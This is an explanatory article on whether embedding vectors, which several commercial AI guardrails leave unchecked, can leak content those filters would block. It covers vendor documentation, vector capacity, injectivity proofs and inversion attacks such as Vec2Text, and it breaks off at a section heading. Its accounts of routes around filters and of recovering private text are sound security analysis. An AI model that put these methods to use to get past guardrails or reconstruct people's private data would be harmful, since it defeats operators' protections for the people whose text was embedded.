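# Can unfiltered embedding outputs leak what text filters were meant to block?

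## What embeddings and content filters are

An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a machine-learning model computes from a text or an image, so that similar inputs get similar lists. Engineers also call the list a vector and the model an encoder. Search engines, recommendation systems and chatbots that look things up in a company's documents rely on embeddings. A content filter, or guardrail, is separate software that inspects what people send to an AI model and what the model returns, and blocks or masks whatever breaks the operator's policy. Guardrails inspect text and, in some products, images. Several widely used ones do not inspect embeddings, so it matters whether someone who has an embedding could recover content from it that the filter would have blocked.

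### From a sentence to a vector

A text encoder first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. These vectors then pass through the many layers of a neural network, where each takes on information from neighbouring tokens, so "bank" near "river" ends up with different numbers from "bank" near "loan". The vectors at each layer, usually one per token, are called hidden states. Finally, the encoder pools the last layer's hidden states into a single vector, the embedding. *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (Song and Raghunathan, 2020) describes two common ways to pool: keeping only the last token's hidden state, or averaging them all.

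As an invented example of averaging, suppose the final layer holds (1, 2, 6) for "Anna", (0, 4, 3) for "has" and (5, 3, 9) for "diabetes". The average, taken position by position, is (2, 3, 6). A thirty-word sentence would have thirty hidden states, but its embedding would still have only three numbers. Real embeddings are much longer. OpenAI's developer guide *Vector embeddings* gives default lengths of 1,536 numbers for its smaller current model and 3,072 for its larger one, whether the input is three words or several pages.

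Many different sets of hidden states can average to the same embedding, so someone who obtains the hidden states has much more information than someone who obtains only the embedding. An experiment that recovers text from hidden states therefore doesn't show how much text could be recovered from an embedding.

Developers train the encoder to give similar texts similar vectors. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method, contrastive learning. Developers collect pairs of related texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it, along with unrelated texts. They then adjust the encoder until the vectors of each pair are close together and the vectors of unrelated texts are farther away. This training neither directly rewards nor penalises the encoder for preserving exact wording. It also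 doesn't give any single number in a vector a meaning that a person could look up.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, a score for how closely two vectors point the same way:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Here are three sentences with made-up vectors:

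| Sentence | Vector |
|---|---|
| A. Anna has diabetes | (2, 3, 6) |
| B. Anna is diabetic | (3, 2, 6) |
| C. The train leaves at noon | (6, 2, −3) |

Each vector has length 7, since its squares add up to 49, so the bottom of the fraction is always 49.

- A and B: (2×3 + 3×2 + 6×6) / 49 = 48/49, or about 0.98
- A and C: (2×6 + 3×2 − 6×3) / 49 = 0
- B and C: (3×6 + 2×2 − 6×3) / 49 = 4/49, or about 0.08

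A score of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction. The two sentences about Anna have nearly identical embeddings although they share only one word, and the train sentence is unrelated to both. OpenAI scales its embeddings to length 1, so the bottom of the fraction is 1 and only the multiplying and adding remain.

### What embeddings are for, and who holds them

The simplest use of embeddings is search. A program encodes the query as a vector, compares it with the stored vector of every document, and returns the most similar documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program uses the same step to find relevant passages and add them to a chatbot's prompt, so the chatbot can answer questions about material that was not in its training data. Recommendation systems find the items whose vectors are closest to that of something the customer liked.

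In classification, the embedding is the input to a second, simpler model. In OpenAI's example, a model that received only the embeddings of Amazon food reviews predicted each reviewer's star rating, from one to five, with an average error of 0.39 stars.

Embeddings are therefore passed from one party to another. The caller, the person or program that sends text to the encoder and gets the vector back, normally has the text already. Callers often store the vectors in a vector database, which programs search by similarity, and another company may well run that database. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes hosted services of this kind, where the data's owner uploads embeddings but never the text itself. Contractors may also receive embeddings. For example, a firm that builds a recommender for a shop may work from vectors of customer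 messages instead of the messages.

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis and Langerak, 2025) notes that engineers have traditionally regarded sending embeddings instead of raw text as the more private choice. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) adds that some organisations may keep only the vectors to comply with rules on holding as little data as possible. The Gradient's *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?* describes the appeal from an engineer's point of view, in which the database fills with seemingly random numbers and no text leaves the organisation.

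The remaining people who might hold the vectors are thieves. Elaasar and Lopes list the places where someone might find vectors: databases, memory caches, traffic between a company's own services, and stolen storage. In April 2025 the security company UpGuard (2025) found 1,170 installations of Chroma, an open-source vector database, that anyone could reach over the internet, and 406 of them returned data to an anonymous visitor. Most of those held little beyond experiments. The finding is also weak evidence about the risk from embeddings, because Chroma typically stores the readable text as well, and a thief who can copy the text has no reason to rebuild it from vectors. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, treats the vectors as a risk of their own. Its *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* lists unauthorised access to embeddings, leakage between customers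 who share one database, and the rebuilding of source text from vectors.

### Inversion, probing and how researchers score them

Someone who has a vector can try to learn about its source in two main ways. Inversion rebuilds the original text or image, exactly or nearly. Probing uses a simple classifier to predict one property of the source, such as the topic or a diagnosis. If the source is "Anna has diabetes", someone might use inversion to try to recover the sentence, or a probe to predict only whether the text mentions a chronic illness.

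Song and Raghunathan classify the two as separate attacks and call probing attribute inference. They focused on attackers with only 10 to 50 labelled examples per category, reasoning that with plenty of labels the task is ordinary machine learning. The star-rating model above is technically a probe, but a probe is an attack only if it predicts a property that the vector's holder was not supposed to learn.

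Probing comes from research on how neural networks work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of that research, points out that an accurate probe shows that a property is present in a model's internal numbers, but not that the model relies on it. That caveat matters little for privacy, where the concern is whether someone can read the property. According to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, researchers often take a probe's low accuracy as a sign that the property is absent. A more powerful classifier may still find it, so one failed probe is weak evidence that the property can't be recovered.

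Experiments on inversion mostly report two scores. Take this original and a flawed reconstruction of it:

- Original: Anna was told on Monday that she has diabetes
- Reconstruction: Anna was told on Tuesday that she has diabetes

Exact match is the percentage of texts that the method recovers in full, so this reconstruction counts as a failure. Morris and colleagues count outputs that match the original perfectly, whereas Elaasar and Lopes ignore capitalization and surrounding spaces. Under their rule, "anna was told on monday that she has diabetes" would count as a match.

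BLEU gives partial credit, on a scale from 0 to 100, for short word sequences in the reconstruction that also occur in the original. Here 8 of the 9 single words do, along with 6 of the 8 two-word sequences, 4 of the 7 three-word sequences and 2 of the 6 four-word sequences. The standard formula multiplies these four shares and takes the fourth root, which gives 0.60, or a BLEU of 60. (It also deducts points when the reconstruction is shorter than the original, which does not apply here.) The score is therefore different from the percentage of correct words, which is 89% in this case.

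BLEU also gives no extra weight to the words that matter most. If the reconstruction had kept "Monday" but replaced "Anna" with "Emma", it would have scored higher, about 86, because a mistake at the start of a sentence spoils fewer word sequences than one in the middle. Yet of the two mistakes, only the wrong name protects Anna. When Morris and colleagues tested their method on clinical notes, they counted recovered first names, last names and full names separately. For sensitive text, such counts are more informative than either general score.

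### What a guardrail checks

A guardrail sits between the user and the model and usually checks both the prompt and the response. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes this process for Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for renting AI models. The guardrail first evaluates the user's prompt against the operator's policies. If the prompt breaks one, the user gets a prepared refusal and the service discards the model's computation. If the prompt passes, the guardrail evaluates the model's response in the same way. If the response breaks a policy, the guardrail either replaces it with a prepared message or masks the offending parts. Otherwise, the user receives the response unchanged.

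The network company Cloudflare offers a similar product, and Liao's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* gives an example of its input check. A user asked a chatbot how to steal company data without detection. The guardrail passed the prompt to Llama Guard, a model that Meta built to recognise unsafe text, which classed it under non-violent crimes. The system blocked the prompt before it reached the chatbot and notified the user.

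The output check is needed because a harmless request can produce a response that breaks the rules. For example, someone may ask for a summary of yesterday's customer calls and get one full of names.

Guardrails look for two kinds of content. The first is harmful material. AWS's *Create your guardrail* lists hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct among its categories, and Microsoft's comparable list for its Foundry platform includes self-harm. The second is sensitive information, which may be harmless in itself and becomes a problem only when the wrong person reads it. Operators can either block the whole message or mask the sensitive part. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* explains that masking replaces personally identifiable information (PII) with a label for its type, so "Anna has diabetes" would reach the reader as "{NAME} has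 diabetes".

The diagnosis survives in that example because the built-in types in AWS's filter include names, addresses, passwords and British and Canadian health-service numbers, but not medical conditions. A clinic that wants to withhold diagnoses has to add its own rule, for instance by defining a forbidden topic. Detection is also probabilistic. The filter relies on context to tell what a name or number is, so AWS advises customers not to submit single words or short phrases. Whether a filter would have blocked a piece of text therefore depends on which rules the operator switched on and, to some extent, on chance.

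### Leaks and bypasses

A leak occurs when someone who receives a vector learns something about its source that they were not meant to learn. A bypass is a leak that gives a person content they did not already have and that the system's own filter would have withheld. Either inversion or probing can produce a leak. When the information is sensitive, a single property, such as a diagnosis, may be the entire secret.

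Suppose a clinic stores its notes as embeddings with a hosting company. The clinic also runs a chatbot with a filter that screens only for violent and sexual content. An employee of the hosting company inverts one of the embeddings and reads "Anna has diabetes". This is a serious leak, but it is not a bypass, because the filter would have let the sentence through.

If the clinic turns on name masking, a chatbot user who asks about the note sees "{NAME} has diabetes". If the system also gives that user the note's embedding, and the user reconstructs "Anna" from it, this is a bypass, because the user has recovered what the filter removed. Inverting the embedding would be neither a leak nor a bypass if Anna's doctor did it, having typed the sentence and received its vector from the encoder.

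## Which guardrails skip embeddings, and why that might matter

Several commercial guardrails do not inspect the vectors that embedding models return, according to their makers' documentation. Some automatically check the text that goes into the embedding model, while others leave that check to the developer.

### Cloudflare and Amazon

Cloudflare's AI Gateway sits between an application and the AI models it calls, and its guardrails first identify the type of model. According to Cloudflare's *Supported model types*, last updated on 24 August 2026, the guardrails evaluate both the prompt and the response when the model generates text. For embedding models they evaluate only the prompt, because the response consists of numbers that are "not meaningful for moderation". They also evaluate only the prompt when they can't identify the model type, so an unrecognised model's response goes unchecked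 even if it is ordinary text.

Like vectors, generated images can skip the response check. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, last updated on 27 August 2026, explains that the guardrails evaluate the text of a response. If an image generator returns a link to a picture, they evaluate the link's text but don't fetch the picture.

Operators can block, flag or ignore each category of content, including privacy violations, with separate settings for prompts and responses. An operator might block privacy violations in responses but ignore them in prompts, since users may want to type in their own details. Private text sent to an embedding model would then pass with no privacy check on the input or the output.

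Amazon Bedrock doesn't run guardrails on embedding requests. AWS's *Supported Regions and models for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, which is undated but recent enough to include GPT 5.5, lists 17 models that don't support them. Nine are embedding models, and five of those are multimodal, meaning they can turn images or other media into vectors, as well as text. If a developer attaches a guardrail to a request for any model on the list, the request fails with an error, but the same request succeeds without the guardrail.

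The other eight models on the list include two for speech, two that reorder search results, and OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5, which produce text. A filter could read that text as easily as any other, so a model's presence on the list doesn't mean AWS considers its output harmless or unreadable. AWS warns customers not to infer support from the type of model. For example, version 1.2 of Pegasus, TwelveLabs' video-understanding model, supports guardrails, but version 1.5 does not. AWS gives no reason for leaving out the embedding models.

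Developers can still check the text themselves with ApplyGuardrail, an operation that runs a guardrail on any content they supply, without calling a model. They could use it on each document before embedding it. Submitting the finished vector would not help, because it contains only numbers.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Whether Microsoft's content filtering is available for embedding models depends on how the customer gets the model. In "serverless" deployments, Microsoft runs the model and the customer only sends requests. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, an undated guide to the older version of its Foundry platform, states that content filtering is not available in these deployments for embedding models or for time series models, which forecast numbers.

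The rules for Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, are less clear. Microsoft says its default safety policies there apply to all models except Whisper, which transcribes speech. Read literally, that includes OpenAI's embedding models. But the tables of specific checks list text, vision, image-generation and audio models, not embedding models. The entry for text models describes models that take in and generate text, and embedding models don't generate text.

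Microsoft's data-privacy documentation, last revised on 3 October 2025, comes closest to settling whether the service checks text sent for embedding. Microsoft includes text submitted to the embeddings operation in its definition of "prompts" and counts embeddings as generated content. It also says the service evaluates prompts and completions for harmful content in real time. The natural reading is that the input check covers text sent to an embedding model, though Microsoft never says so explicitly.

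Developer references don't resolve the question. Microsoft's 2024 *Reference* for the embeddings call in Azure Machine Learning, a related service, lists a specific error for prompts that trigger a content filter, so its designers evidently expected an input check. Microsoft's *Get Embeddings*, which covers a slightly later interface, lists only a general error. In both, a successful call returns vectors and token counts but no moderation result.

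Even if the input check runs, it may miss personal data. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the filter for personally identifiable information as analysing the text of completions. An embedding model returns no text, so that filter would have nothing to analyse. "Anna has diabetes" would also pass the check for harmful content, since it is not hateful, sexual or violent.

OpenAI leaves developers to decide whether to moderate the text they embed. Its moderation tool is a separate, free service that scores text and images for categories such as harassment, self-harm and violence. OpenAI's current guide, whose examples use GPT-6.2 Astra, explains how to request these scores along with a generated response but describes no such option for embeddings. The reply format in OpenAI's *Embeddings* has fields for the vector, its position in the batch, the model's name and the number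 of tokens, but none for moderation.

A developer can send the text to the moderation tool before embedding it. But the tool has no category for personal information, and OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block.

### Products that check text before embedding it

Portkey, a company whose gateway also sits between applications and models, lets customers run guardrails on text before it reaches an embedding model. For example, a customer might have the gateway refuse any text that fails a check for personal information. Portkey warns that without guardrails, sensitive customer data can leak into vector databases and toxic content can contaminate the systems that use them. It also mentions regulatory compliance and the money companies waste embedding poor-quality text.

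A module for the website software Drupal takes a similar approach with OpenAI's models. A developer complained on Drupal's website that the module sent text to OpenAI's moderation service on every embedding request, even when they had set an option to skip that step.

These checks apply to the text. Portkey says it runs only pre-request checks on embedding requests, so its guardrails don't inspect the vector either.

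### The case for skipping vectors

Cloudflare's stated reason is sound but incomplete. If Llama Guard, its text checker, received the vector (2, 3, 6) from the earlier example about Anna, it would have only three numbers and no sentence to classify. An engineer couldn't write a simple rule for such numbers either, because their meaning varies between encoders.

Some filters work on vectors, such as the prompt classifier in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024), but they must be set up for a particular encoder. According to *Semantic Screening Guardrails*, the documentation for a gateway that compares requests with examples of forbidden text, a similarity threshold chosen for one embedding model will screen differently with another.

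A stronger reason is that an embedding model cannot introduce harmful content. Unlike a chatbot, it only converts the input it receives, so a check on that input has already covered everything that the vector could reveal about it. Information theory has a precise version of this point, called the data-processing inequality. Let X be the text, S a secret that someone might learn from it, and V the vector that the encoder computes from X alone. Then

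I(S; V) ≤ I(S; X)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The encoder can preserve the secret, blur it or lose it, but it can't add to what the text already gave away. Someone might guess an author's age from a vector, for instance, but the text would have supported at least as good a guess.

The caller also usually has the text already, whether it contains harmful material or private facts. For example, a person can't get instructions for making a weapon by calling an embedding model, because they would have to supply the instructions first.

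Finally, checks take time. Cloudflare estimates that its guardrails typically add about half a second to a request. At that rate, embedding a million documents one after another would take nearly six days longer. Checking the vectors as well would add to the delay, and would find nothing new if the input check was sound.

### Where that case depends on the setting

This reasoning works well when a guardrail has checked the input and the vector stays with the person who supplied the input. But the input check may be missing. Bedrock doesn't check embedding requests unless the developer adds a separate step, Microsoft offers no check for embedding models in serverless deployments, and OpenAI leaves input checks to the developer. An outage can also remove a check. Microsoft notes that if its filtering system is down, the request still completes without filtering. Cloudflare also lets the request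 through if the operator has only set categories to flag, but blocks it if any category is set to block.

An input check may also apply the wrong rule, because whether text is acceptable can depend on who will read it. A doctor is allowed to enter "Anna has diabetes" into a clinic's records, so an input filter should let the sentence through. The clinic may still want an output filter to mask the name when a receptionist asks the chatbot about the same note. The data-processing inequality guarantees only that the note's vector contains no more information than the note itself, which is not enough when the receptionist isn't supposed to see the whole note.

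The risk also depends on who receives the vectors. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a developer embeds Amazon food reviews written by customers. The developer can already read the reviews, so inverting the vectors gains them nothing. But if a contractor is given only the vectors of a shop's customer messages, inverting them could reveal text the contractor never had, and a guardrail that skips vectors doesn't check what the contractor receives.

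### The argument that vectors open a way around the filter

The opposing argument has four premises:

1. The vector leaves the system unchecked.
2. The vector holds the content, either the exact words or at least the sensitive fact.
3. Someone who could realistically receive the vector can read that content from it.
4. That person gains content which the system's own filter would have withheld from them, and which they did not already have.

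If all four are true of the same vector and the same recipient, there is a bypass. Evidence for them from different settings doesn't necessarily establish one. For example, a laboratory may recover whole sentences from one encoder's vectors, while a contractor who holds vectors from another encoder may be unable to recover anything.

The providers' documentation mainly concerns premise 1 and supports half of it. Cloudflare states that its guardrails don't evaluate vectors, and the documentation for the other products described above doesn't mention a check on them. Whoever builds the application decides whether the vector leaves the system. An ordinary user of a document-search chatbot typically receives only the written answer and has no vector to invert, but a hosting company, a contractor or a thief might have one.

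Later sections test premises 2 to 4 against published experiments. Premise 2 covers a range of claims, because people seek different amounts of detail. Someone looking for a password needs every character, but the general subject of a text may be enough to reveal a diagnosis. Text length could also matter, since the vector stays the same size however long the text is.

Premise 3 is a separate claim because a vector can contain information that a given person cannot extract. Extracting it might require access to the encoder, a large collection of texts paired with their vectors, or expertise that the person lacks. A hosting company's engineers might therefore be able to extract information that a casual thief could not.

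Premise 4 depends on the filter's settings as well as on the recipient, as the earlier examples of the clinic's chatbot illustrate.

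## Whether a vector holds the text it was made from

Premise 2 is that the vector holds the content, either the exact words or at least the sensitive fact. According to Elaasar and Lopes, companies that store embeddings often assume instead that an embedding keeps a text's meaning but discards its wording, so nobody could rebuild the original.

It is easy to run together three claims here:

1. Different texts get different vectors.
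2. The vector determines the text, meaning that only one text could have produced it.
3. Someone can compute the text from the vector in practice.

If no two texts had the same vector, each vector would determine its text. But researchers can check this only for the texts they have sampled, and a database may store rounded vectors, which could be identical for two texts even if the original vectors differed. Even when a vector does determine its text, someone who has the vector may be unable to recover the text, just as a detective can't identify a person from a fingerprint without other prints to compare it with.

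### How much a vector could hold

A computer stores each number in a vector with a fixed number of bits, so the vector can hold only a limited amount of information. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, turn this into a limit on text. If a vector has d numbers of b bits each, and tokens come from a vocabulary of size V, the vector can encode at most

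L = (d × b) / log₂ V

tokens. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and log₂ V is roughly how many such questions it takes to pick one token out of V. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that is about 14.97 bits per token. A vector of 768 numbers, a common length, then compares with two texts as follows:

| Item | Bits |
|---|---|
| 32-token text, at most | about 480 |
| 768 numbers at 8 bits each | 6,144 |
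| 768 numbers at 16 bits each | 12,288 |
| 8,192-token document, at most | about 122,600 |

The short text would take up about 4% of the 16-bit vector, and it would still fit easily after rounding each number to 8 bits. The long document could need ten times the space available. By the formula, the vector can hold about 820 tokens, or 410 after rounding. Even the 3,072-number vector from OpenAI's larger embedding model could hold only about 3,280 tokens, assuming 16 bits per number and the same vocabulary.

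Beyond the limit, there are more possible texts than vectors, so some texts must share a vector. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) uses a similar counting argument to show that a transformer with limited precision can produce only a finite number of different outputs from prompts of a given length.

The number of bits in a vector limits how much information it can hold, but doesn't show how much of the text is actually in it. An encoder that returned the same 768 numbers for every input would produce vectors with just as many bits, and they would reveal nothing about the text.

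### Fitting 1,500 tokens into one vector

Kuratov's team tested how much of this capacity a language model could use. For each text, they searched for a single input vector that would make the unchanged model write that text. With Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, they got at least 99% of tokens correct for texts of up to 1,568 tokens.

That score overstated how well the model could reproduce the text, because the model was given the correct preceding tokens at every step. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) had it write unaided, and an early mistake often ruined everything after it. On average it got only about 40% of the tokens right. They then lengthened each text one token at a time until the model could no longer reproduce it perfectly. The model reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens without error.

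The limit depended on how predictable the text was. Kuratov and colleagues could fit only 792 tokens of randomly chosen words, about half as many as for novels. But the vector removed a similar amount of uncertainty in both cases, about 4,500 bits for random words and 4,900 for novels. The model can predict much of a novel without the vector, so the vector has to supply only the rest.

Real documents therefore need fewer bits than the table suggests. In the experiments by Tarasov and colleagues, the vector supplied roughly 3 bits per token of a novel, compared with the 15 counted above. At that rate, an 8,192-token extract would need about 25,000 bits, still twice the capacity of the 768-number vector, which would be full at around 4,000 tokens. This is a rough estimate from one model and one kind of text.

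In practice, the model that reads the vector may recover much less text than the vector could hold. Pythia-160M, a small model whose input vectors also have 768 numbers, recovered only 80 tokens, or about 400 bits. Tarasov's team found that models with more layers and longer internal vectors could recover more.

The researchers found these vectors by searching for numbers that would trigger the right output. None were embeddings, which an encoder computes from the text without optimizing them to trigger that output. The results show that one vector can be enough to produce a long text, but they don't show that a search engine's vectors are enough.

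### What encoders keep

In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) tested whether text could be recovered from the embeddings of ordinary language models. Badger used the last token's final hidden state as the embedding and, without changing the original model, trained a decoder to recover the text from it. Training for each decoder was limited to about 24 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip. The table gives the percentage of tokens the decoders recovered from varied web text.

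| Model | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 40.2% | 11.6% | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 34.8% | 11.2% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion parameters | 35.7% | 12.7% | 6.6% | 5.6% |

The length of the vectors doesn't explain the low scores. Badger also trained a model specifically to reproduce its input, and a fresh decoder recovered 77% of the tokens in 512-token texts from its embeddings. When Badger retrained such a model for search, using contrastive learning, the figure fell to 5.5%, compared with 4.7% for a model with no training at all. The vector's length hadn't changed, so the retraining must have caused the drop. This is probably the best evidence that embeddings built for search lose most of the wording of longer texts, although Badger's models were small.

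Low recovery is weaker evidence that a vector doesn't hold its text when the text is short, because a better decoder might succeed where this one failed. Morris and colleagues used a method that repeatedly checks and corrects its guesses, and recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly from a different encoder's embeddings. Recovery also depends on the kind of text. With BERT and 16-token texts, Badger recovered 72% of tokens from mathematical web pages, which are less varied, compared with 40% from general ones.

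A vector can also hold information that a particular method can't recover. Seputis and colleagues found that rounding each number in an embedding to 8 bits made reconstruction much less accurate, even though the rounded vector still had 6,144 bits, which is ample for a short text.

### The proof that language models are injective

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this is true of decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chatbots, with probability one. In these models, each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The theorem concerns the final hidden state of the last token, and it has four main assumptions:

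- The vocabulary and the maximum text length are finite.
- Every component of the network is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness.
- The model's initial weights come from a continuous random distribution, as they usually do.
- Training consists of a finite number of ordinary gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof starts with two different texts, s and s′. Let θ stand for the model's weights and r(s; θ) for the vector that the model gives to s. Then define

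h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

which is zero exactly when the two texts collide, meaning that they get the same vector. Because h is real-analytic, there are only two possibilities. Either it is zero for all weights, or it is zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou's team rule out the former by constructing weights that give the two texts different vectors. A random choice of weights then has no chance of landing exactly on the curve, and since there are finitely many pairs of texts, the same is true of all of them together. Finally, they show that gradient descent can't squeeze a spread-out range of weights onto such a thin set, so training doesn't create collisions.

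They also looked for collisions in six trained models and found none among 100,000 texts, or about 5 billion pairs. This is modest evidence on its own, since a 32,000-token vocabulary allows about 10¹⁴⁴ different texts of 32 tokens, but it agrees with the theorem.

Nikolaou and colleagues rebuilt all 100 of their test prompts exactly from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. But they used the hidden state of every token, so a 20-token prompt came with 20 vectors. They say the prompt can in principle be recovered from the last vector alone, but leave an efficient method to future work. The theorem therefore supports the "invertible" in the paper's title only in the sense that the vector determines the text, and doesn't show that someone can compute the text from it.

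### Why the proof may not cover a stored embedding

Many encoders fall outside the theorem. BERT, for instance, isn't a decoder-only model, because each token's hidden state depends on the tokens on both sides. Such encoders would need a new proof, though a similar one might work.

Pooling also removes the theorem's guarantee, but it doesn't prove that any two texts have the same embedding. Many sets of hidden states have the same average, but most of those sets don't correspond to any text, so actual texts might still all have different averages. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025) therefore goes a little too far when it gives pooling as the reason that the mapping between texts and embeddings is not one-to-one.

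Rounding is a more serious problem, because the theorem is about exact numbers. Two vectors that differ only slightly can become identical when a database rounds them. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, worked out when this can't happen. Suppose that rounding moves each number to the nearest multiple of δ, and that m is the smallest distance between the vectors of any two texts. Each number moves by at most δ/2, so a vector of d numbers moves by at most √d × δ/2. Two vectors can't meet if their combined movement is smaller than the gap between them, which gives the condition

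δ < m / √d

For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 numbers per vector, the rounding step must be less than 1/64 of the smallest gap to guarantee that there are no collisions. Coarser rounding doesn't always cause collisions.

In experiments with up to 100,000 texts, von Strauss found no collisions at the models' usual 16-bit precision or after rounding the vectors to 8 bits. Rounding the vectors to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. Nikolaou's team found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the model's weights, not the vectors it produced, so the results don't conflict.

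If texts are long enough, some different texts must share the same vector. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and at 16 bits per number its vectors have room for about 3,860 tokens. Beyond that length there are more possible texts than vectors, even if the unrounded vectors would all differ. Von Strauss also found that, among the pairs of texts that were hardest to tell apart, each changed token tended to move the vector less as the texts got longer, so a single name or date is easier to lose in a long document.

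### Unrelated texts with similar vectors

*Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (Song, Rush and Shmatikov, 2020) gives another reason to doubt that a vector determines its text. It defines semantic collisions as texts with unrelated meanings that a model scores as similar. Adding specially constructed text to irrelevant documents raised their median position in search results from 1,000th to about 10th. If a model can score unrelated texts as similar, someone who tries to rebuild a text by matching its vector might end up with the wrong one.

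But these are not collisions in the sense of the injectivity theorem, because two vectors can have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and still be different. Some of the models that Song and colleagues tested read both texts together and return a score, rather than comparing embeddings. Many of the constructed texts were also gibberish, so a person expecting a clinical note or an email could reject them.

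Collisions could mislead the method used by Morris and colleagues, which searches for text whose embedding matches a given vector. They first assumed that collisions are "rare and can be ignored". When they later compared 1,000 reconstructions with the originals, very few had a closely matching vector but very different wording. They concluded that collisions either don't exist or that their model had learned not to produce them. In either case, collisions didn't hinder reconstruction. However, they tested nothing longer than 128 tokens, so their result doesn't rule out problems with documents of several thousand tokens, where the capacity count makes collisions unavoidable.

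### Premise 2 for short and long texts

For texts of about 32 tokens, premise 2 is true in its strongest form, at least for some widely used encoders. The vector can hold many times more information than the exact words require, and researchers have recovered the exact words of most passages they tested. They could not have done that by guessing among 10¹⁴⁴ possibilities, so the information must have been in the vectors.

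A vector of 768 16-bit numbers can't hold the exact wording of every 8,192-token document, and probably can't hold that of a typical one. It has enough room for the wording of a few hundred tokens, but Badger's results suggest that encoders trained for search use little of that room.

A sensitive fact takes far fewer bits to store than the text around it. Picking one diagnosis from a list of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and one name from a million takes about 20. The vector of a long medical record could therefore lose nearly all of the wording and still hold the diagnosis.

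## Rebuilding text from its embedding

The vector of a short text can hold its exact wording, but premise 3 also requires that someone can turn the vector back into words. In 2020, researchers could recover only an unordered set of words. By 2023, they could rebuild most 32-token passages exactly under favourable conditions. The success rate has sometimes fallen below 10% for longer texts or unfamiliar subjects.

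### From loose words to whole sentences

Song and Raghunathan tried to recover the words of a sentence from its embedding, but not their order. Embedding every possible sentence until one produced the right vector would have taken far too long, so they trained a model to predict the words from the vector. The model learned from a large number of ordinary sentences paired with their embeddings, and they tested it on 100,000 other sentences from books.

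They scored the results with F1, which combines two percentages. Precision is the share of predicted words that really were in the sentence, and recall is the share of the sentence's words that the model predicted:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best model had a precision of 77% and a recall of 72%, for an F1 of 74%, with vectors from ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. With the other three encoders, F1 was between 55% and 63%.

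*Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* (Li, Xu and Song, 2023) points out that recovering a sentence's words can still leave its meaning unclear. For example, someone who recovers "Alice", "likes" and "Bob" can't tell who likes whom. The paper also found that the earlier methods mostly recovered common words such as "the", which reveal little.

Li and colleagues instead trained a language model to start from the vector and write a sentence one word at a time. On casual conversations, this raised F1 from 36–41% to 53–63%, depending on the encoder. On Wikipedia sentences, F1 rose only from about 32% to about 35%.

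The output now read like a sentence but seldom matched the original. Morris and colleagues later tested both earlier methods on 32-token Wikipedia passages. Each method recovered about half the words, but neither rebuilt any passage exactly, and both had BLEU scores of 1 or lower out of 100.

### How Vec2Text corrects its guesses

Morris and colleagues improved on this with a method called Vec2Text, which checks each guess against the vector it is trying to match. In outline, it works like this:

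1. A first model reads the target vector and writes a guess at the text.
2. The encoder that produced the target vector embeds the guess.
3. The program compares the two vectors.
4. A second model reads the guess, the two vectors and the difference between them, and writes a corrected guess.

The last three steps then repeat. The second model was trained on many pairs of imperfect guesses and correct texts, so it can use the difference between the vectors to infer which words to change.

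In one of the paper's examples, the target was the vector of a sentence that gave a German painter's name, profession, and date and place of birth. The first guess had the right name and country but the wrong date and town, and it called him only an artist. Its vector had a similarity of 0.85 to the target. The second guess had the right year and the full profession, painter and glass artist, but still had the wrong day and town, and its similarity was 0.99. The third guess got every fact right and lacked only a comma in the date, and its similarity also rounded to 0.99. The fourth guess restored the comma and had a similarity of 1.00.

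The method's accuracy depends mostly on comparing each guess's embedding with the target embedding. Morris and colleagues also trained a version that revised its text without embedding each new guess. It rebuilt 4.2% of passages exactly, compared with 52.0% for the version with the comparison after the same number of rounds. The first guess mattered much less. Starting from random words instead of a proper guess reduced the share of passages rebuilt from 52% to 50%.

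Anyone who uses Vec2Text must therefore be able to run the encoder and first train the two models on texts paired with their vectors. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes later methods that require less.

### What Vec2Text recovered in 2023

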